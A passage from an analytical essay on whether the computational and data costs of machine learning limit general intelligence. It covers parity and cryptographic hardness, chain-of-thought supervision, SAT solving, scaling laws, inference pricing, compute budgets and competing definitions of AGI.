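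The networks showed no visible progress for most of training and then improved suddenly. Barak and colleagues found that the weights on the relevant bits had been growing slowly the whole time. At the start of training, the gradient is slightly larger for relevant bits than for the others, and repeated steps amplify the difference. If the networks had been guessing at random, some would have succeeded early, but none did in a million trials.

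This is a success for gradient descent, since the networks had no prior information that only a few bits mattered. But the number of examples needed can rise quickly. In theory, detecting the difference from one simple starting point takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. That is 27,000 for four bits out of 30 and 10²⁷ for ten bits out of 1,000, even though 80 examples are enough to determine which ten bits matter. The measured exponent also grew as n increased.

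### Functions that cryptography protects

If current beliefs about ciphers are right, cryptography provides functions that are hard for all learners, unlike parity, which is hard only for some. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to 1994 work by Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant.

The argument shows how an efficient learner could be used to break RSA encryption. In RSA, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. An attacker can therefore encrypt random messages to produce as many training examples as needed, each pairing an encrypted message with the last bit of the original. If a learner could use these examples to predict the last bit of new messages noticeably better than chance, the attacker could use its predictions to recover entire messages. Cryptographers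 believe that no efficient method can do this. If they are right, no efficient learner can predict the last bit noticeably better than chance.

Fairly shallow networks of simple threshold units can compute such functions if someone who knows the private key sets the weights. So the obstacle is finding the network, not its size. The result doesn't depend on gradient descent, errors in the labels, or a limit on the size of the learner's program, as the Ingenia theorem does. It does assume that RSA is secure, and a large quantum computer would break RSA. Joshi and colleagues list other assumptions that lead to the same conclusion, including the difficulty of finding short vectors in a lattice.

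Like the Ingenia theorem, this result doesn't show that any particular natural task is hard. Cryptographers choose functions whose examples show no usable pattern, but simple methods can partly detect the patterns in the labels of photographs and the next words of sentences.

### Showing the steps

Learning parity takes far less search if the examples include intermediate results. Suppose a teacher combines the ten relevant bits two at a time and writes down the result of each of the nine steps. The learner still doesn't know which bits go into each step, but it can study each step separately, with only about 500,000 pairs of bits to test. The nine steps together require about 4.5 million tests instead of 2.6 × 10²³. About 30 examples are enough to identify every pair with near certainty.

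Kim and Suzuki proved that a simple transformer can use this help. Their method trains the model on each step, given the correct results of the earlier steps. A single gradient update is then enough to learn any parity on d-bit inputs from somewhat more than d² examples. They also trained models on 100,000 examples of 64 bits each, of which up to 32 were relevant. A model that received only the final answers never did better than chance, while one that saw the correct steps learned the task. A third model was graded on its steps but had to continue from its own earlier results, and it failed because its mistakes accumulated. A check that stopped the model from building on uninformative results fixed this.

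Kim and Suzuki also made the task easier by fixing part of the network so that it turned the average of two bits into their parity. Training only had to find which two positions to combine.

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) had already proved a much more general result for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. If the training examples include suitable intermediate results, such a network can learn any function computable in polynomial time, using polynomially many examples and updates. Without the intermediate results, some of these functions are impossible for any polynomial-time algorithm to learn, under standard assumptions like those used in cryptography.

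Each step has to be small, because in the theorem the resources needed for learning grow exponentially with the number of earlier results a step uses. Each step must also be very reliable, because the chance of a wrong final answer can be as high as the sum of the chances of error at each step. To guarantee 99% accuracy, a chain of 1,000 steps needs an error rate of one in 100,000 per step. Even so, including the working in training examples can help in practice. In an experiment cited by Wies and colleagues, it raised accuracy at adding eight-digit numbers from about 35% to over 99%.

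### Less search rather than less data

Joshi and colleagues separated how the steps affect the amount of data needed from how they affect the amount of computation needed. They studied a very simple generator, which takes a weighted sum of the last d bits, writes a 1 if the total is high enough and a 0 if it isn't, and then repeats this with the new bit included. After T repetitions, the last bit is the answer.

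On the order of d² examples are enough to learn such a generator even if they contain only the final answers, and Joshi and colleagues don't know whether seeing the steps reduces the number needed. The effect on computation is much larger. When the steps are visible, each bit in the chain gives the learner a separate condition on the weights, and linear programming finds weights that satisfy them all in polynomial time. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no polynomial-time learner can succeed when the steps are hidden.

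Joshi and colleagues then asked whether the same approach could give an efficient universal learner. As with Solomonoff's method, the number of examples needed to identify a program depends mainly on the program's length, even if it runs for a very long time, but the program is hard to find. The researchers constructed a class of generators that can imitate any Turing machine with a given number of states. When the learner is given the machine's steps, it can find the right generator in time polynomial in the machine's running time, and the number of examples it needs still depends mainly on the program's length.

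A learner that sees a written trace of a program's steps doesn't need to search for the program, because each step shows what one rule does and the learner can copy the rules one at a time. A Turing machine with 100 states and three possible tape symbols, for example, has 300 rules to copy. AIXItl needs its exponential search because nobody shows it how the right program works.

### Who supplies the steps

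The main question is therefore where the steps come from. If they come from a computer program that already solves the task, the learner is copying an existing solution, which can be useful but doesn't solve a new problem.

Text written by people contains many worked solutions that a learning system can use. People can often write down the steps of a calculation or an argument even when they can't describe how they chose them. But they leave out steps they find obvious, and they have written little about how they recognise a face or keep their balance.

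A learner can also try to find the steps itself. Language models often learn this way. The model writes out its reasoning, a program checks only the final answer, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) analyses when this works. In the paper's simplified setting, the learner already has a set of basic skills and has to discover which one to use at each step.

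The outcome of training provably depends on a ratio, calculated for each skill at each step. The ratio is the probability of a correct final answer if the model uses that skill, divided by the probability if it uses another. Training makes the skill more common if the ratio is above 1 and less common if it is below 1. If the right skills have a clear enough advantage, the number of training rounds needed grows only as the square of the number of steps.

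Barzilai and colleagues proved that training on final answers can go wrong even on very simple tasks if the model is poor at the outset. For example, suppose a model facing a yes-or-no question can either take a correct first step or guess the answer. Guessing succeeds half the time. If the model is so bad at the remaining steps that a correct first step leads to the right answer only 40% of the time, training will teach it to guess. If a better model reached the right answer 90% of the time after that step, the same training would reinforce taking it.

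Success can also be too rare to learn from. If a task has 20 steps with ten equally likely choices at each, and only one sequence gives a right answer, a model would need about 10²⁰ attempts to succeed once. Training that rewards only correct final answers would then have almost nothing to reinforce.

A small amount of help can avoid this long search. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a method that shows the model most of a worked solution and asks it to finish it. When the model succeeds often enough, the method shows it less. In a test with a chain of parities, this method worked, while ordinary training on solutions followed by rewards failed with the same number of examples. Someone still had to provide full solutions at the start, though the model eventually solved the problems without them.

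### Planning and logic in practice

Planning problems also need search, but the learner or machine usually knows the rules. Goldfeder and colleagues stress that planning is intractable in general. Tom Bylander's work in the 1990s supports this claim. He proved that deciding whether a standard planning problem has any solution is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

Many useful planning problems are much easier than that. Suppose a robot has to rearrange blocks into certain stacks, moving one at a time. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, but the robot can avoid an exponential search if a plan up to twice as long is acceptable. It can put every misplaced block on the table and then build the stacks. This moves each misplaced block at most twice, and any plan has to move it at least once.

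For harder problems, engineers often translate the question "is there a plan of at most T steps?" into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of the variables that make the formula true. No solver can be fast on every formula unless P equals NP, but solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables from checking computer chip designs. A million variables have 2^1,000,000 possible combinations of values, which is also LeCun's count of the inputs from one eye.

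Modern solvers can rule out many of these combinations at once. A solver chooses a value for one variable, works out what follows, and continues until it finds a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it identifies the choices responsible and adds a rule that forbids them from occurring together again. If ten choices were responsible, the rule eliminates one combination in every 1,024, or 2^999,990 in total. This works well on industrial formulas, probably because their variables are connected in regular ways, though theorists don't fully understand why it works so well.

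The success of solvers counts against using worst-case results to predict how a machine will do on real problems. It also counts a little against Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialisation, because the same solver can check chips, make timetables and plan a robot's movements. But formulas don't have to be large or exotic to defeat it:

- The formula stating that 30 pigeons can each have their own hole among 29 has only 870 variables. A person can see that this is impossible by counting. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of reasoning most solvers use needs exponentially many steps to show it.
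- Random formulas with three variables per clause are hardest when there are about 4.3 clauses for each variable. At a few thousand variables, no known solver can reliably prove that such a formula has no solution.
- A formula for factoring a 2,048-bit number used in RSA has several million variables, about as many as a large industrial formula, and nobody is known to have solved one.

Hidden parity also belongs on this list. In the 1990s, researchers published a set of test formulas that encoded the problem of finding a parity hidden among 32 bits when some of the labels are wrong. The formulas had only about 3,000 variables, but solvers failed on them for years. In 1998 Joost Warners and Hans van Maaren solved them with a program that recognised the parity equations and handled them with algebra before searching.

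## Whether real costs outgrow budgets and efficiency

Theorems about learning rarely give numbers an engineer could put in a budget. For language models, researchers have found some of those numbers by training many models of different sizes and recording how much computation each improvement takes.

### The price of a lower loss

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model that treats them all as equally likely has a loss of 10.8. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

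Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls as a power of the computation used for training, C:

L = (C₀/C)^0.05

Researchers call a relationship like this a scaling law. C₀ is a constant. Doubling the computation lowers the loss by about 3.4%, so halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computation.

The formula lets the loss fall all the way to zero, which Kaplan and colleagues didn't expect to happen. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss left. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor, E:

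L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The last two terms are the reducible loss, the part that a larger model and more data can remove. Fitting the formula to more than 400 models gave α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Halving the reducible loss requires 7.7 times as many parameters and 11.9 times as many tokens. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so it grows about 91-fold.

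The two figures differ so much partly because the first is for halving the whole loss, including the part that no model could remove. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving this floor out of a fit can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

Halving the reducible loss improves a model's predictions only slightly. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their formula gives it a loss of about 1.94, and the floor is 1.69. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of 14.4% for the correct next token. Halving the reducible loss would take 91 times as much compute and raise that probability to 16.3%, while a perfect model would reach 18.5%.

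Scaling laws predict loss well, but loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, because a small change in loss can accompany a large change in ability. Chinchilla took the same computation to train as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters and less training data. By the formula, Chinchilla's loss is only about 3% lower than Gopher's, but it scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

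In later fits, halving the loss, or the part of it above an estimated floor, mostly takes between 91 and a million times the computation. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents and reports one case with and without a floor. Without a floor, the exponent for computation is 0.067, so halving the loss takes about 31,000 times the computation. With a floor, the formula fits much better and the exponent is 0.120, so halving the loss above the floor takes about 320 times the computation.

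Hoffmann's own exponents are also uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the fit, disputes its confidence intervals. If α and β were both 0.35, each halving would take about 52 times as much computation, instead of 91. The floor is hard to measure too. *Predict before you train* (2026) applies the same formula to models that classify jets of particles, but the data couldn't determine how much error was unavoidable. In the fits that include a floor, each halving takes roughly 50 to a few hundred times as much computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that exponents also differ from one range of sizes to another, so it isn't safe to extend these lines very far.

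### Steep but polynomial

Under Hoffmann's fit, the computation required scales as the reducible loss to the power −6.5. This growth is polynomial, but the power is so high that cutting the reducible loss to a tenth takes about three million times as much computation.

Under the power law, each halving of the reducible loss multiplies the required computation by 91. If computation instead grew exponentially with the inverse of the reducible loss, and the first halving multiplied it by 91, the second would multiply it by 8,281 and the third by about 69 million.

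Polynomial growth can still require more resources than are available, and some physicists think it does for large language models. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argued that scaling laws severely limit how far these models can reduce the uncertainty of their predictions. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, take typical exponents to be between 0.05 and 0.10. At 0.10, halving the loss takes 1,024 times the resources. In physics simulations, a good grid method needs only 1.4 times the resources to halve its error. Monte Carlo methods, which average over random samples, need four times the resources, which physicists consider poor.

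The exponents Succi and colleagues use leave out the floor, which is the loss that remains because text is unpredictable. They reply that including it makes the problem worse, because the total loss falls more and more slowly as a model gets near the floor. That is true, but it doesn't show that the learner is inefficient, since the same would happen to a perfect learner. No computer can get the average loss below ln 2 when predicting tosses of a fair coin, for example. Succi and colleagues' comparison with simulations still holds after this correction, since even 50-fold is far more than fourfold.

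They also offer Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan's explanation for the small exponents. If the data vary along d independent directions, dividing that space into N cells makes each cell about N^(−1/d) wide. If a learner fits a flat surface to a smooth function within each cell, its error is proportional to the width squared, and its squared error to the width to the fourth power. The loss then falls as N^(−4/d).

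This is a milder form of the curse of dimensionality. The resources needed grow exponentially with d, but d is fixed for a given kind of data, so they grow polynomially with accuracy. Succi and colleagues conclude that any data with more than 40 dimensions must have an exponent below 0.1, but this doesn't follow, because they introduce 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent. They put the dimension for language models at around 100, which would guarantee an exponent of at least 0.04, and Hoffmann's α is more than eight times that.

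Some researchers use "exponential" to describe a different measurement. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compares how often a concept appears in a model's training data with how well the model handles it without further examples. The title refers to the finding that accuracy rises by a constant amount each time the number of examples is multiplied by a fixed factor. If ten times as many examples add ten percentage points, going from 30% to 60% takes a thousand times as many.

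That growth ends when accuracy reaches 100%, so it can't continue the way 2ⁿ does, but it is still a serious problem for rare things. A bird that appears in one caption in ten million would have about 40 pictures in a collection of 400 million. Getting 40,000 by enlarging the whole collection would take 400 billion pictures. Sending someone to photograph the bird would be far cheaper, provided somebody knows in advance which bird the model will need.

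People also call AI spending exponential because it multiplies every year. That growth reflects companies' choices and is compatible with any scaling law. Scaling laws also don't answer the older question of how cost grows with problem size. They relate cost to accuracy on one kind of data, and have no variable for problem size like the number of discs in the Tower of Hanoi.

### Paying for every answer

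Since 2024, developers have improved models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The philosopher Toby Ord has made a case for pessimism that depends less on loss, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises and replies to it.

Ord thinks reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but someone has to pay for the longer output every time. Suppose training costs a billion dollars, the model answers ten billion questions, and each answer takes a dollar's worth of computation. Training then adds ten cents to the cost of each answer, and more users would reduce the ten cents but not the dollar.

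He also thinks reinforcement learning itself gives poor returns. In a chart OpenAI published with its o1 model, using about 100 times more computation per answer raised the score on a mathematics competition from around 20% to 80%. About 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the first improvement would take 10,000 times more training.

Epoch AI replies that Ord's evidence is weak. The chart had no numbers on its horizontal axis, and Ord's estimate depends on slopes read from a few points. In another study, at much smaller scale, a better training method more than doubled the slope. A change of that size would remove the difference Ord found.

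Ord's point about longer outputs holds up better, and Epoch AI largely accepts it. He estimated that over seven years the leading models' parameters grew about 4,000-fold, while the number of tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains offset part of this increase. He also asked how much it costs for an AI system to do an hour's worth of human work, and whether that hourly cost is rising, which benchmark scores don't measure.

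Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has compared the cost of AI and human work using time horizons published by METR, a group that tests AI systems. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. According to Redwood Research, leading models do tasks of that length for about 3% of what a person would cost, and this share hasn't risen as the tasks got longer. So the bills have grown because the models do more work. If the 3% is the cost of one attempt, a success costs about 6%, and someone also has to pay to check which attempts failed. Even so, the cost would have to rise more than tenfold relative to human wages before it became the main obstacle.

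### Text and experience

More computation requires more data, and the supply of human-written text is limited. According to Hindustan Times, LeCun estimated in February 2026 that all public text on the internet totals about 10¹⁴ bytes. At four bytes per token, that is 25 trillion tokens.

This would already be too little for the largest models if developers followed Hoffmann's recipe. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the largest known, would need about 41 trillion tokens. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues made a much higher estimate in 2024, of about 300 trillion usable tokens. That would be enough for a run 54 times larger, which developers would reach in two and a half years if runs grew fivefold a year. Developers already stretch the supply by repeating text, generating it, and spending more of their computation on reinforcement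 learning, but none of these methods adds much information about parts of the world that nobody has written about.

In an October 2023 panel discussion recorded by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023), Hassabis compared the internet to the coal and oil of the Industrial Revolution. He said people had built up a huge store of information without intending it as fuel for AI, and he thought it held more than anyone had realised. The comparison also suggests a worry he didn't raise, that AI training could use up data faster than people produce it, just as people can burn coal faster than it forms.

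LeCun drew the stronger conclusion that training on text alone can't produce human-level intelligence, because a child also takes in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes in four years. His figure for the child is plausible. At 11 waking hours a day, it comes to 1.7 million bytes a second, or a little under one byte a second for each of the two million fibres in the optic nerves.

But the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. What a child sees changes little in a tenth of a second, while text is much less repetitive. Children born blind also grow up to be as intelligent as other people, though they receive almost none of those 10¹⁴ bytes. LeCun may still be right that text leaves out too much about physical movement. He pointed out that no robot can do what a cat can, and a shortage of the right kind of data would explain that better than a shortage of bytes.

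For language itself, people need far less data than Chinchilla did. Someone who listened to 150 words a minute, ten hours a day, for twenty years would hear about 660 million words. Chinchilla's training text contained roughly 1,600 times as many.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, disputed this kind of comparison on the same panel. He said people had been comparing what an MIT undergraduate and a blank network can learn from a little data. Given the same new task, he said, the undergraduate and a trained language model differ much less in how many examples they need, because both start with a very rich set of expectations.

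Hinton's comparison is the right one for judging how well a system will pick up its next task. The trillion words still count, but as earlier preparation, like the undergraduate's evolution and childhood. A company can also copy a trained model as often as it likes, whereas every child has to learn to talk. Needing extensive training once is a weaker objection to a system than needing it for each new skill, but the stronger objection still applies to any skill that the original data didn't prepare the model for.

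### Cheaper abilities and dearer records

Costs would quickly outgrow budgets if methods did not improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates of how fast methods improve. The computation that image classifiers need to reach a fixed accuracy has halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold gain each year, though the interval runs from four to 25 months. An estimate based on the prices of openly available language models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, puts the gain at about 3.2-fold a year. In December 2025, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of about sixfold a year, with a range from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

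One analysis of 2012 to 2023 gives a much lower figure. It accounts for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining factor is only about 2.6 over eleven years, or 9% a year.

Hoffmann's recipe is an example of an efficiency gain that depends on scale. With ten times the computation, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann and colleagues would multiply both by about 3.2. The recipes differ more as the computing budget grows, so switching to Hoffmann's saves more, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) derives a formula for the saving. A developer with a small budget gains little from such improvements. One that stopped increasing its computation would also lose much of its expected progress in efficiency, so we can't treat growth in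 computation and growth in efficiency as independent.

Prices for using models show how much of this reaches customers. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined the number of tokens that models used on three tests with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year. They attribute a roughly threefold yearly fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. They had too little data on the coding test to be sure that the cost fell there.

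Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. This can happen even while the price of a fixed score falls. If the price of a given amount of computation falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, achieving the best score costs ten times as much. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, about half of the measured progress disappears when the cost of running the test is held constant. Cost made much less difference for mathematics and coding. The rise in the cost of running the best model is less certain than the fall in the price of a fixed score, because the data included only five to seven record-setting models for each test.

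Epoch AI answers Ord by pointing to falling prices. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December a newer model needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. If a new ability costs $50,000 to use at first and that cost falls tenfold each year, it costs $500 after two years. Epoch AI adds that small models trained to imitate larger ones do better on benchmarks than in practice, so the true cost may be falling more slowly. In September 2026 David Roodman and Lynette Bye, also writing for Epoch AI, estimated that the cost falls 13-fold a year.

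*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives a lower estimate. Using 21,024 posted prices, it finds that the price per token, adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The estimate ranges from 29% to 59% depending on how measurement error is treated and which benchmarks are included. This is much slower than a fivefold fall, partly because Zhu's index covers the whole market, whereas the other studies follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Almost all of the fall came when new models arrived, and the adjusted price did not fall from January to July 2026.

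Customers want completed tasks, and a lower price per token may not make a task cheaper if the model needs many more tokens to complete it. Zhu therefore also tried to measure the price per task and found that the data "do not establish" any decline, though they don't rule one out. Zhu's token counts all came from the summer of 2026, and the series covers only 14 of the 87 models behind the 13-fold estimate.

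In some recent robot tests, the model with the cheapest tokens was the most expensive to use. *OpenRUA* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 cost $93.30 per successful task, while two models with higher token prices cost $18.90 and $11.20. Asking GPT-6 Astra to reason more at each step lowered its average cost per attempt from $11.80 to $10.00, even though it wrote more per step.

### What one puzzle costs

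ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Prices for this test have fallen further than for almost any other.

In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on the test run by the ARC Prize foundation. Gundlach and colleagues put the cost at about $3,000 per puzzle. ARC Prize later verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per puzzle. Within 15 months, the cost per puzzle fell by a factor of about 5,800 and the error rate fell from 12.5% to 2%. If the cost had fallen five- to tenfold a year, it would have dropped by a factor of between 7 and 18 over the same period.

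Most of the difference comes from the starting price. OpenAI also ran o3 with 172 times less computation, which would have cost about $17 per puzzle, and it scored 75.7%. The expensive version made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle instead of six, which roughly halved the errors. Measured from the cheaper version, the price fell about 34-fold while the score rose by 22 points. ARC Prize later suspected that o3's true costs were about ten times higher, because OpenAI had never set a price for that version. If so, both declines would be ten times larger.

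The evidence supports both the pessimists and the optimists. Halving the errors by brute force raised the cost 172-fold, as pessimists would expect from a scaling law with a small exponent, but better models then made the brute force unnecessary. Developers had years to prepare for this kind of puzzle, so the same progress can't be expected on every task. A low price on a familiar test is also weak evidence of the price of a new one, such as ARC-AGI-3.

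### Money, power and chips in late 2026

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending was growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. At that rate, Anthropic would be spending about $2.6 trillion a year by late 2029 and $10 trillion by late 2030, around a third of current US GDP. The growth therefore has to slow within a few years, however the technology develops.

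Power sets a similar limit. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* prices a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, plus $0.9 billion a year to run it. At 10¹² operations per joule, such a centre could do about 8 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, 16 times as many as the largest known training run used. A run 91 times the size of the largest would take six of these centres, costing about $220 billion, which governments and the biggest companies could pay. Another 91-fold increase would take more than 500 centres, about $20 trillion and 15% of the world's electricity during the run. So with present chips and methods, developers can afford roughly one more halving of the reducible loss.

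Epoch AI reports that the supply of AI chips also falls short of demand, even though their total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Training runs have been growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the largest run's share of the world's AI chip capacity would nearly double each year. Total capacity for running AI agents grew faster, by 4.6-fold, because newer chips also have better memory and connections.

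When spending stops growing, progress will depend on cheaper hardware and better methods. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the price of a given amount of computation falls by 30% a year. Combining this with the estimates of efficiency gives the time needed for a 91-fold improvement:

| Source of the efficiency estimate | Gain per year | Years if computation grows fivefold a year | Years if spending stays constant |
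| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 2.7 | 10 |
| Image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Prices of open language models | 3.2-fold | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.1 |

*The last column assumes that hardware prices keep falling by 30% a year.*

Which estimate is right matters little while budgets grow quickly, but once they stop growing, a halving could take two years or ten depending on the estimate. The first row may be the most accurate then, because it leaves out gains that appear only as computation increases.

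To tell whether inefficiency has become the real limit, it is better to measure the cost of a completed task as a share of what a person would charge than to look at the bill alone. A bill can also rise because people are paying for longer and more valuable work. Redwood Research's figure of 3% has stayed level so far, but if it doubled every year, it would pass 100% in about five years.

Another warning sign would be a new ability that stayed expensive. Ord's argument holds only if the price of each ability stops falling soon after the ability appears, and most of the evidence up to 2025 is against this. The best evidence for it is that Zhu's index did not fall in the first half of 2026, but seven months of list prices per token are too little to establish a trend. If the price of completing the same tasks, at the same reliability, barely fell for two or three years while record results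 kept getting more expensive, it would be hard to keep calling the cost temporary.

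## What a claim of generality should state when resources are limited

Whether needing a lot of resources makes a system less general depends on the definition of "general". Researchers have proposed several, and they disagree about which resources should count.

### Free computation

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment can be any game, problem or situation that a computer could simulate. The agent acts, and the environment returns observations and rewards, which can never add up to more than 1. Legg and Hutter score an agent π by

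Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, as in Solomonoff's method of prediction.

An environment with a 20-bit program can therefore add at most about a millionth to the score, and one with a 1,000-bit program at most 10⁻³⁰¹. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low because it does only one fairly complex thing. A very simple learner that records which action has brought the best reward after each observation would score higher, because this method helps somewhat in many environments.

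The formula has no term for computation. The environment waits for each action, so an agent that thinks for a million years before every move scores the same as one that makes the same moves at once. AIXI gets the highest possible score, although no computer can run it. But learning slowly from experience does lower the score. If an environment offers rewards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for a correct action on each turn, an agent that gets the first three turns wrong loses 7/8 of the total.

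Legg and Hutter deliberately left computation out of their definition of intelligence. They thought that adding resource limits would be "either superfluous, or wrong". The limits would be superfluous if every real agent already has limited resources, and wrong if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, because nobody would call the resulting machines unintelligent for using so much computation. They also pointed out that we wouldn't think a rat with human abilities was more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

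A test that waits for the agent to act still needs resource limits, even though the rat example is a good argument about the word "intelligence". A driver who takes a minute to react to a pedestrian has failed, and an environment that pauses for every decision can't detect that failure.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because K isn't computable. Legg and Hutter said they were offering a definition rather than a test, and suggested approximating it with randomly generated environments. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) considers a different weighting, the Speed Prior, which favours environments that a computer can run quickly. This accounts for the computation the environment needs, but not the agent's own.

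### Paying for knowledge and experience

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, measures how efficiently a system acquires skill. For each task in a stated range, he calculates roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

He then weights the result by how much we value the task and averages over the range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is high when doing well on the test requires much that the system couldn't get from its training or starting knowledge. He measures prior knowledge and experience as shares of the information in the shortest program that solves the task.

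Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with 10% of the necessary information. One needs experience worth 20% and the other needs 40%. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of starting information and experience gives 0.5/0.3 and 0.5/0.5, so the system that needs less experience scores 67% higher. A program with the solution built in scores very badly even if it never makes a mistake.

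Chollet's measure also leaves out computation. A learner that needed very few examples could score well even if it spent a thousand years searching through programs after each one. Chollet acknowledged this and listed computation, time, energy and risk as factors that other researchers could add. He focused on information because he thought that would help AI research most at the time.

### Matching people

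Other researchers take human ability as the standard. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, including Legg, rank AI systems by how well they perform and how broad their abilities are. Bakshi (2026) writes in *What General Intelligence Requires* that they placed the leading language models of the time at the "Emerging" level of AGI and thought no system had reached the "Competent" level.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt tests that psychologists use on people and combine the results into a score from 0% to 100%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains that this score is the average over ten abilities, one of which is speed. A system that was hopelessly slow but did everything else perfectly would score 90%. So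 would a system whose only flaw was that it could store nothing in long-term memory, although that would disqualify it from most jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues require 100% for AGI, so neither system would qualify, but both would look closer to AGI than they are.

In early 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that human-level AI already exists. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their article and the discussion that followed. They use a common informal definition of such AI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They argue that we credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, and that current language models often do better than we require of people.

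Critics objected that these models need far more data than children. Chen and colleagues replied that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took a year. That is true of their current play, but the difference in learning speed would matter a great deal if both had to learn a new game by next year. Chen and colleagues judge a model by its present skill, while Chollet looks at how little it needs to acquire a new one, so they could reach opposite verdicts on the same model even if they agreed about everything it does.

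In the discussion, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran noted that a universal Turing machine usually runs a program much more slowly than a machine built for it, and so might be less intelligent if intelligence includes acting quickly enough. Another philosopher, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it a bias to require physical skills. Chen and colleagues could have answered him by listing the tasks they had in mind.

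### Speed of adaptation

Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors would replace the goal of AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which they define as AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly the system learns new tasks. They say that a good definition must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and that every rival definition fails at least one of these tests.

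Goldfeder and colleagues call the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent because humans aren't truly general. But "general" can describe a limited range of abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues state exactly which abilities they mean, so their definition doesn't contradict itself. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that the word matters because it may lead researchers to aim only at imitating people. That is a reasonable concern about the goal, but it doesn't make the definition inconsistent.

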